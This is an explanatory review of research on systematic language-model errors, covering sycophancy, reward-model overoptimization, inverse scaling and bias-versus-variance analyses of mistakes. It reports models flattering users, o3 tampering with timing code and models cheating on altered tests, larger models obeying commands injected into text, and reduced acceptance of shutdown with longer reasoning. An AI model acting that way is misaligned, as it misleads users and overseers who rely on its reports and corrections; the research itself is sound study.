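Training on human preferences explains only part of sycophancy. Perez and colleagues found about as much of it in models that had not yet had this training. A base model may have learned from its training text that people in conversation tend to agree, and a larger model picks up such cues better. But preference training does little to correct sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed a large set of human comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

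In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Model size was not a factor. A few months later, OpenAI reported that after training against sycophancy, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 on an internal test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). So the rise in sycophancy with scale that early studies found is not inevitable, and developers can reverse it by changing what they reward.

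Developers still have an incentive to make models sycophantic, however. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted those models more. A developer who trains on such ratings, or who tries to keep users coming back, is therefore still rewarding the error.

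Measuring sycophancy also takes care, because a model is sometimes right to change its answer when a user objects. *SycEval* (2025), by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, found that models changed their answers after a user objected in 58% of cases. In about three-quarters of those, the model replaced a wrong answer with a right one. In the rest, about 15% of all cases, it abandoned a right answer.

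### Optimizing an imperfect reward

Sycophancy is one example of a general problem. Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train on a proxy, such as a reward model or a set of automatic tests. At first, a better proxy score usually means better work. After enough optimization, a model can raise its proxy score in ways that make the work worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how much a language model's answers really improve when it is optimized against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model's ratings instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to match those ratings, and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. They used the large model to check whether the answers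 had really improved.

One way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the true quality R followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them). The constant α describes the initial benefit of optimization, and β describes how fast errors in the proxy spoil it. Quality rises until d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β), and then falls. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the formula was R = d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls.

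With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at 1.0, when the model generates about 150 answers and keeps the best. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak rises to 1.25 and comes at about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models did improve the constants in this way. Scaling up the reward model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed where the peak came.

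In other settings, more capable systems exploited the proxy more. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained agents of different abilities on rewards that differed slightly from the intended goal. In a traffic simulation, the goal was short journeys, but the reward was high average speed. Small networks improved the traffic, but larger ones stopped cars from joining the motorway, which kept the cars already on it moving fast while the others waited. In some cases, performance on the intended goal dropped suddenly at a certain level of ability, and the results from smaller agents gave no sign that it would.

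By 2025, language models that write and run code were doing similar things, usually called reward hacking. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that timed its program. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in 0.7% of attempts. One important difference was that the model could see how the research tasks were scored. Ignorance of the user's wishes doesn't explain the cheating, because o3 answered no all ten times METR asked it whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted.

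*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes cheating easier to count by altering the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so a pass shows that the model cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark, and stronger models generally cheated more than weaker ones. The conditions again had a large effect on cheating. Hiding the tests or forbidding the model to change them reduced it, and so did letting the model stop and report that the tests were faulty.

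## Errors that grow with scale

Stronger models cheated more on ImpossibleBench, probably partly because their training had rewarded them for passing tests. Some errors also grow in base models, which have had no such training, because models that predict text better reproduce more of its mistakes.

An early example came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022. It asks questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The larger models tested gave fewer correct answers than the smaller ones. If many web pages warn that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a larger model will have learned the claim well enough to repeat it, while a small one may not have.

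### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, described a public contest to find more tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants submitted at least 300 test examples, results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models and an argument for why the task mattered. The organizers then ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid people to answer a sample of questions from each winning task to check that the official answers were correct, because true-or-false questions with the labels swapped would show inverse scaling too. People agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

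The contest drew 99 entries over two rounds, and 11 of them won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won the $100,000 grand prize or any of the five second prizes, largely because no entry showed convincingly that the model failure it identified would matter in practice.

McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes. One is a strong prior, where memorized text overrides the instructions in the prompt. In Memo Trap, a winning task, the model must write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models tended to favor the usual ending, "fonder", more strongly than smaller ones did.

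"Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better" also attributes some of these errors to unwanted imitation of mistakes in the training text, and it explains TruthfulQA the same way. In Modus Tollens, the only Inverse Scaling Prize winner in this group, a model reads two statements, for instance that John has a dog if he has a pet, and that he has no dog. It must then decide whether it follows that John has no pet. The conclusion does follow, but people often get this kind of inference wrong. In most model families, the small models were right nearly 100% of the time and the large ones almost never. But the correct answer to every question was "yes", so a small model could get full marks just by favoring "yes". The drop therefore probably overstates how much worse the larger models were at logic.

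Some tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that a model can confuse with the real one. NeQA, for example, adds "not" to ordinary multiple-choice questions. One question asks what a beagle is not, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models guessed, but larger ones did worse than chance because they connected beagles with dogs and overlooked the "not".

The last cause is a set of correct but misleading examples in the prompt. Hindsight Neglect shows a model ten bets and labels each as a good or bad decision. In these examples, every good bet wins and every bad one loses. The final question describes a bad bet that won, and many larger models called it a good decision because they had learned to judge bets by their outcomes.

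Performance did not worsen steadily on every winning task. Prompt Injection asks a model to repeat or capitalize sentences and to ignore any commands inside them. Performance first improved with scale, as models learned to copy the sentences, then worsened as still larger models began to obey the commands.

In other cases, only relative performance declines. McKenzie and colleagues cite tests of Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, on prompts with subtle bugs. Larger versions wrote more correct code than smaller ones even after a buggy prompt, but the gap between their results on buggy and clean prompts was wider.

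### Trends that reversed in larger models

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 winning tasks. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for Prompt Injection, where it gives loss (lower is better). For the last column, the prompt included one solved example with its reasoning written out (chain-of-thought prompting).

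| Task | Proposed cause | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, with reasoning example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Misleading examples | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 97.1 |
| Repetitive Algebra (solving equations after examples that mostly share one answer) | Misleading examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | 64.5 |
| Sig Figs (rounding to significant figures) | Distractor | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 32.5 |
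| NeQA | Distractor | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 89.0 |
| Into the Unknown (choosing which new fact would help) | Distractor | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 83.4 |
| Pattern Match Suppression (breaking a pattern on request) | Distractor | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 52.2 |
| Modus Tollens | Unwanted imitation | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 100.0 |
| Resisting Correction (copying text without fixing its errors) | Strong prior | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.1 |
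| Memo Trap | Strong prior | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 82.5 |
| Redefine (using a new meaning for a symbol) | Strong prior | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 71.4 |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | Strong prior | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Not tested |

Wei and colleagues classed six of the trends as U-shaped. Repetitive Algebra improved at every size, and the remaining four tasks (Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression, Redefine and Prompt Injection) still counted as inverse scaling. On four of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest model, with 540 billion parameters, was still less accurate than the smallest one. It was more accurate only on Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs.

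Their explanation, which they call speculative, is that each task contains a distractor task as well as the real one. A small model can do neither, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can do only the distractor task, so it gives the wrong answer. A large enough model can ignore the distractor and do the real task.

Adding one solved example to the prompt, even without any reasoning, turned all four remaining inverse trends flat or U-shaped. Including the reasoning raised the largest model's accuracy on most tasks, though the model did worse on Sig Figs and Repetitive Algebra than with the original prompt.

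Wei and colleagues list TruthfulQA among the tasks on which other researchers had already seen performance fall and then recover as models grew.

Later models have overcome some of these failures. McKenzie and colleagues found that GPT-4 was almost perfect on Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, but did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ran nine of the tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3. All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on the two tasks with misleading examples. On the other tasks, accuracy mostly stayed level or rose as the models reasoned for longer, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap with extended reasoning than without it. This experiment did not compare models of different sizes or include Sig Figs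 or Prompt Injection.

### Forecasting growth that may suddenly stop

A more recent case of inverse scaling had not reversed in the best models tested. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave about 30 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, the early parts of number series and asked them to forecast later values. Many of the series grew faster and faster and then collapsed, as an epidemic does. The researchers ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, so the rankings reflect training methods as well as scale.

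They also built a benchmark from a strategy game in which AI players run rival civilizations. A model reads a report on the state of the game and forecasts quantities such as a civilization's treasury or population. The table shows the rank correlation between capability and forecast accuracy. A negative number means more capable models made worse forecasts.

| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, shortest forecast | +0.67 |
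| Strategy game, longest forecast | −0.42 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from 2006, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Simulated straight-line growth, then a crash | +0.61 |
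| Recent US influenza seasons | +0.14 (not significant) |

The straight-line series also crashed, yet more capable models forecast them better. A crash alone is therefore not enough to make more capable models forecast worse than less capable ones. Accelerating growth also seems to be necessary.

Each model gave five numbers for every forecast: the values that it thought the outcome had a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of staying below. Merrill and colleagues turned these into a full probability distribution and scored it with the continuous ranked probability score:

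CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, and y is the actual outcome. 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when z is at least y, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The CRPS adds up the squared penalty over every possible threshold, while the more common Brier score applies it to a single yes-or-no question, such as whether cases will exceed 500.

The two scores can rank the same forecasts differently. Suppose a disease causes 500 cases this week and 1,000 in the week being forecast. A bold forecaster gives a 95% chance that cases will exceed 500 and puts the 90th percentile at 100,000. A cautious one gives an 80% chance and a 90th percentile of 5,000. The bold forecaster does better on the yes-or-no question, with a Brier score of 0.0025 against 0.04. But the standard penalty for a 90th percentile that turns out too high is a tenth of the overshoot,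 which is 9,900 for the bold forecaster and 400 for the cautious one.

The models showed the same pattern. Across the four game quantities that often decline, the correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 for the shortest forecasts to −0.57 for the longest. At the 10th percentile it hardly changed. More capable models raised their upper estimates to match the accelerating growth but did not lower their low estimates enough to compensate. When the researchers converted the same forecasts into answers to yes-or-no questions, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.50.

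The researchers compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters to separate the effects of size and post-training. On simulated epidemics, greater size and post-training each made long-range forecasts worse, and combining the two made the forecasts worse still. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

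The researchers tried several remedies:

- They told the models that the trend might not continue. This did not help on COVID-19 or hyperinflation, but it weakened the effect on house prices.
- They told the models what the numbers represented. On COVID-19, naming the country and start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For measles, a sentence saying that the data described a communicable disease moved it from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks. On hyperinflation, naming the episode made no difference.
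- They looked separately at models that reasoned before answering. In the game, the correlation among these models was −0.56, worse than for the whole group, although this compares different sets of models.

When asked directly, models correctly identified the hyperinflation crisis in 46 of 48 cases, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain their failure on it. While forecasting late-1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the inflation. It still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

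Part of the result may come from the choice of series. The researchers picked the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because growth had stopped in them, which penalizes any forecaster who reasonably allowed for more growth. The measles data avoid this problem because they include every season with enough data. But the 95% confidence interval for the 20-week correlation runs from −0.69 to −0.03, so the strength of the effect is very uncertain. Newer models may do better. The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 155 on the capability index, while Epoch AI's *Models* lists 166 for an OpenAI model from September 2026.

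### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Using more test-time compute can also make a model less accurate. Gema and colleagues designed tasks to show this and tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. In one experiment, they told each model to reason for more or less time. In another, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

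The simplest task was counting to two. In one question, you have a board game and a video game, and the task is to give the number of games you have. The question also includes irrelevant details, such as a 13% probability that the games are imported. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered 2. With a large reasoning budget, it considered 2 several times but kept returning to the percentages, and finally multiplied 13 by 2 to get 26.

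On questions like this, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30% in tests with five distracting details where the model chose how long to reason. OpenAI's o3 was much steadier, but when the researchers worded a trivial question like a famous puzzle, such as the birthday paradox, it often tried to solve the puzzle instead. Adding irrelevant details made o3 more accurate, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognize.

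Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours predicted grades best, but when Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Giving the models examples of real students and their grades removed this effect in every model except o3-mini.

The researchers also used logic puzzles in which a model must work out who lives where from a list of clues. When models chose how long to reason, their longer answers were less accurate. The extra reasoning may not have caused these errors, because a model that is already going wrong on a puzzle may write more as a result. Asking models to reason for longer is a better test of causation, and on the puzzles it gave mixed results, with some models improving. But on the counting task, Claude models became less accurate with longer reasoning in both experiments.

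On a question about being shut down, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% with more reasoning, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other 14 safety tests showed no clear trend.

Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on ordinary school arithmetic. The problem also depends on the kind of distraction. Irrelevant remarks about philosophy or psychology lowered accuracy on the counting task by at most about two percentage points. Most of the questions were artificial, so the experiments don't measure how often long reasoning causes errors in everyday use.

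### Whether the larger model lacks the ability

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* tested 31 models on 1,485 benchmark problems and found 115 (7.7%) on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion. It attributed the larger models' failures to prompts. To test that explanation, it gave the 115 problems to three small and four larger models and asked for short answers, for example under 50 words in mathematics.

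Short answers raised the larger models' accuracy by 26.3 percentage points and lowered the small models' by 3.1, which cut the small models' lead from 44.2 points to 14.8. The results varied by benchmark. In the table, a negative lead means the larger models did better.

| Benchmark | Problems | Small models' lead, normal answers | Small models' lead, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
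| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |

The larger models could therefore solve many of the problems they had failed. Short answers did not help on BoolQ, perhaps because those questions require combining information from several sentences.

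The gain may not all come from brevity. The study picked these problems because large models had failed them, and some of those failures were probably accidents of the original prompt, so almost any new prompt would have raised the large models' scores. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the small models had done unusually well on these problems and their scores should have dropped too, but they dropped only a little. Testing short answers on the other 1,370 problems would help show how much of the gain comes from brevity. The two complete reversals, on MMLU-STEM and GSM8K, are also based on at most 24 problems.

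In models that handle both images and text, longer answers helped instead. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) retested 375 cases in which a smaller model had beaten a larger one, asking both models to reason step by step. The smaller model's typical advantage disappeared, and in 101 cases the larger model did better. But the smaller model kept a clear lead in 96 cases, so a lack of reasoning explains only some of the failures. Such cases were a minority of all comparisons, and many involved visual perception or spatial reasoning across several images.

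### Instructions that go against habit

If larger models simply had stronger habits, they should find unusual instructions harder to follow. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inverse IFEval* with 1,012 questions in Chinese and English. In some, the model must write code without comments, or a sentence with exactly two typos. In others, it must get a certain number of easy questions wrong. One group contains faulty questions, such as a multiple-choice sum with no correct option, and the model should point out the fault.

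Larger models did better overall. The table shows percentage scores on the English questions for two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, with and without reasoning.

| Qwen3 model | All questions | Faulty questions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, no reasoning | 30.4 | 27.0 |
| 235 billion parameters, no reasoning | 40.3 | 34.8 |
| 30 billion parameters, with reasoning | 49.2 | 11.1 |
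| 235 billion parameters, with reasoning | 54.2 | 5.9 |

Despite its name, the benchmark does not show inverse scaling with size. The reasoning versions also scored higher overall, but they were much worse at pointing out faulty questions, and the Chinese results show the same drop. In AbstentionBench, too, training models to reason made them less likely to say that a question had no answer. Reasoning doesn't always have this effect, since o3 and GPT-5 scored 57% and 60% on the faulty questions.

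Later models have done better on the benchmark as a whole. The best overall score in 2025 was about 76%, from o3. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports 80.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 77.1% and 69.3% for two of ByteDance's own models. ByteDance also helped create the benchmark.

### Whether the cause predicted which trends would reverse

McKenzie and colleagues thought that performance on tasks with distractors or misleading examples could become U-shaped, because a capable enough model would identify the real task. They found strong priors and unwanted imitation harder to predict. A larger model might learn when to follow the prompt instead of memorized text, or the memorized text might become even harder to override. They expected vulnerability to prompt injection to keep growing unless developers changed how they train models. They made these predictions after seeing the PaLM results and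 some from GPT-4.

The PaLM results give this account little support. Two of the four distractor tasks became U-shaped, and so did two of the four strong-prior tasks. A stricter standard requires the largest model to beat the smallest, which happened on three tasks: Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra and Sig Figs. All three are among the six tasks with distractors or misleading examples, but three tasks picked at random from the 11 would all fall in that group about 12% of the time.

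GPT-4's results fit somewhat better. It did well on Into the Unknown, a distractor task on which PaLM's performance had not recovered, and badly on Memo Trap, a strong-prior task. It also solved Modus Tollens, the unwanted-imitation task, on which McKenzie and colleagues had found it hard to predict how performance would change with further scale.

Wei and colleagues' explanation could not have predicted which tasks would recover with scale. They named a distractor for all 11 tasks, including the four on which PaLM had not recovered. If a trend stays inverse, one can always say the models are still too small, because the theory doesn't specify what size would be enough.

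As a stricter test of their explanation, Merrill and colleagues predicted, before they looked at measles or influenza, that inverse scaling would appear only where growth accelerates and may then suddenly reverse. It appeared for measles but not for influenza, whose epidemics rise less steeply. This matched their prediction, but their explanation leaves open whether more capable models will eventually stop making the error.

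## Systematic errors and random errors

Systematic errors recur every time someone asks a model the same question, while random errors vary between attempts. Asking several times and combining the answers can remove random errors but not systematic ones. So if the errors that remain in larger models were mostly random, developers could fix many of them with more test-time compute.

### Bias and variance in a single model

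Statisticians call the recurring part of an error bias and the changing part variance. (Bias in this sense has nothing to do with prejudice.) Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100, and a model's five estimates are 104, 108, 110, 112 and 116. Their average is 110, so the bias is 10. The estimates miss their own average by 6, 2, 0, 2 and 6, and the mean of the squares of these numbers, 16, is the variance. Measured from the true value, the mean squared error is 116:

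error = bias² + variance

116 = 100 + 16

The average of many such estimates would settle near 110. That removes the variance but leaves a squared error of 100.

Textbooks use the same formula, plus a third term for noise in the data, but with a different source of randomness. Their variance is how much models would differ if they were trained many times on different samples of data. Studies of a finished language model keep its parameters fixed and vary only the prompt and the random choice of tokens. This changes how some errors are classified. If a model gets a date wrong because of an accident of its training, a retrained copy might get it right, so the textbook definition counts the error as variance. The finished model repeats the mistake every time, so for a fixed model it is bias.

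### What a majority vote can remove

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model picks the right one with probability p on each independent attempt. A majority vote over nine attempts is right if at least five attempts are right. The probability of this is the sum of C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9−k) for k from 5 to 9, where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of nine.

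| Chance that one attempt is right | Majority of nine | Majority of an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 60% | 73% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 27% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0% |

Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be selected, whether or not that answer is right. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives the limit in the last column. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a test and a 40% chance in the other half. Voting raises its accuracy on the first half and lowers it on the second, so its average accuracy stays at 50%.

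Real tests show the same split. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) asked two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in the GPQA Diamond benchmark 64 times. Compared with a single attempt, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Yet it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. These counts include tiny drops, but the largest were 47 percentage points for Qwen and 46 for Llama. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also found that voting helped on easy questions and was neutral or harmful on hard ones.

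When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote by being the most common, even without a majority. If a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 10%, and a large vote will pick the right one. If all the mistakes are the same wrong answer, that answer gets 60% and wins.

### Measuring the random share of error

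Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the errors of more capable models are mostly bias or mostly variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks were MMLU, GPQA, the software bugs in SWE-bench, and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as its attitude to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. On MMLU and GPQA, they asked each question three times with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt.

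Their main measure is error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Both totals cover all the questions in a set. A score of 0 means that every error recurs, and a score of 1 means that all the error is random. Because the score is the random share of total error, it can rise even as random errors become rarer.

The letters in a multiple-choice test have no average, so for these questions the researchers split the loss instead:

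average loss = KL(y, f̄) + average of KL(f̄, f)

Here y puts all its probability on the correct option, f is the distribution given by one of the model's answers, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The researchers combined all the answers into a central distribution, f̄, by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each option and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The first term corresponds to bias² and the second to variance.

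Errors were more random on questions that took more reasoning and on software tasks that took more actions. Such questions are usually harder, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence. Raising the reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, slightly lowering error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

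The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on question difficulty. The researchers sorted MMLU questions into equal groups by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but rose on the hardest ones, where variance fell more slowly than bias. The researchers call this upward trend noisy. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, showed a similar rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 did not.

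Hägele and colleagues also built an artificial test of whether networks learn the right goal before they learn to pursue it reliably. They trained networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function, in this case a stretched bowl in four dimensions. They measured bias as the distance from the average end point to the true minimum, and variance as the scatter of the end points. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. They concluded that larger networks learn the objective faster than they learn to follow it over a long sequence of steps.

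However, variance in this experiment comes from differences between 4,096 starting points, rather than between repeated attempts from the same one. The networks always chose the most probable token, so a network would take the same path every time it started from the same place. If it always went wrong from one particular starting point, that error would add to the variance even though it would recur on every attempt.

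The researchers tested ensembling, or combining answers, by drawing 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell as theory predicts, in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group, while bias stayed the same. In the earlier numerical example, averaging four estimates would cut the variance from 16 to 4 and the total error from 116 to 104, so the random share would drop from 14% to 4%. A majority vote can do worse than averaging on a question the model usually gets wrong, because it turns a tendency towards one answer into a firm choice.

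### The industrial-accident forecast

From these results, Hägele and colleagues forecast that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will usually fail inconsistently and not because they are pursuing a wrong goal. They compare such failures to industrial accidents. In a blog post about the paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The classic worry about misalignment is instead that a very capable system will competently pursue a goal nobody wanted.

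They give two reasons beyond the data. First, a language model has to learn to act like an optimizer, and they see no reason this should be easier to learn than anything else. Second, random mistakes build up over a long task unless something corrects them, and an AI acting in the real world often can't undo a step and try again.

The forecast has an exception when developers train a model on the wrong objective. A more capable model will pursue that objective more accurately, so Hägele and colleagues expect bias from this source to dominate eventually. They conclude that reward hacking and badly specified goals deserve relatively more attention. Their experiments don't test this case because the tasks had clear right answers.

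### How accuracy affects the score

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed challenge to these findings in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They ran the original code on invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options. In the table, m is the share of answers that matched the most common one, and g is the share that were right.

| Right answer, A | Wrong answer, B | Wrong answer, C | m | g | (1 − m)/(1 − g) | Error-incoherence from the code |
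|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 8/9 | 8/9 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum score, and one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. A model that leans slightly towards the right answer scores higher than one that answers at random.

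These scores follow from how the code treats single-letter answers. It gives the chosen option a probability of almost 1 and every other option about 10^(−12), so each wrong answer has a loss of −ln(10^(−12)), or about 27.6. The average error is therefore about 27.6 × (1 − g). The geometric mean greatly exaggerates the lead of the most common answer. In the third row, A has only 44% of the answers but gets about 95% of the central distribution. Bias² is then roughly 27.6 × (m − g), which is zero whenever the right answer is the most common, and variance is roughly 27.6 × (1 − m). Dividing variance by error gives the formula in the sixth column. In the last row, the options are tied, so the central distribution gives each a probability of one-third. Bias² is therefore ln 3, or 1.10, out of a total error of 18.4, which explains the 0.940.

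In a narrow sense, the score of 1 is the intended result, because a model that is usually right errs only when it departs from its usual answer. But the score is misleading as a description of the model, since even a very steady model can get the maximum.

The score also tends to rise as models improve. Over a whole test, it roughly equals the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Here is an invented example with 100 questions and nine attempts at each.

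| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong, with the same answer | 50 | 10 |
| Other questions | 50, each right 7 times out of 9 | 90, each right 8 times out of 9 |
| Answers that differ from the most common one | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 550 | 180 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The larger model changes its answer less often, yet its score nearly triples because it has eliminated most of its systematic errors.

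Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with a different split, based on the Brier score, but that split also depends on accuracy. If a model gives the right answer with probability p and a single wrong answer otherwise, its variance is 2p(1 − p) and its error is 2(1 − p). The ratio of variance to error is then p, the model's accuracy on that question.

Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original answers from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with four other measures: the entropy of the answers, how often two answers to the same question disagree, how often an answer differs from the model's most common one, and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families.

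These measures describe how erratic a model is overall, rather than what share of its errors are random. They fall as accuracy rises, because a model that is always right is also consistent. So larger models are more consistent on hard questions, but a larger share of their remaining errors may still be random.

Graham and colleagues also suspected that some inconsistency in earlier studies came from vague questions or from questions on which a model has no preference. To rule out both, they wrote 175 short questions, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 grouped the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow, harmful material, such as insecure code, contradicted themselves far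 more. A low score doesn't prove that a model is consistent in general, because the questions resemble those on which developers train their assistants to give firm answers.

### Does the forecast follow?

Other critics, in an online discussion of the paper, objected to basing a forecast on its measurements. A model whose tiny remaining error is nearly all variance would have an error-incoherence close to 1, which they did not find reassuring, and a broken model that always gives the same output would score 0. They also argued that a small network's bias in the optimizer experiment comes from lack of skill, so the decline in that bias is weak evidence about whether a capable system would have the wrong goal. And a system that hid its aims would give the expected answers during testing, so the test would detect neither bias nor variance from those aims.

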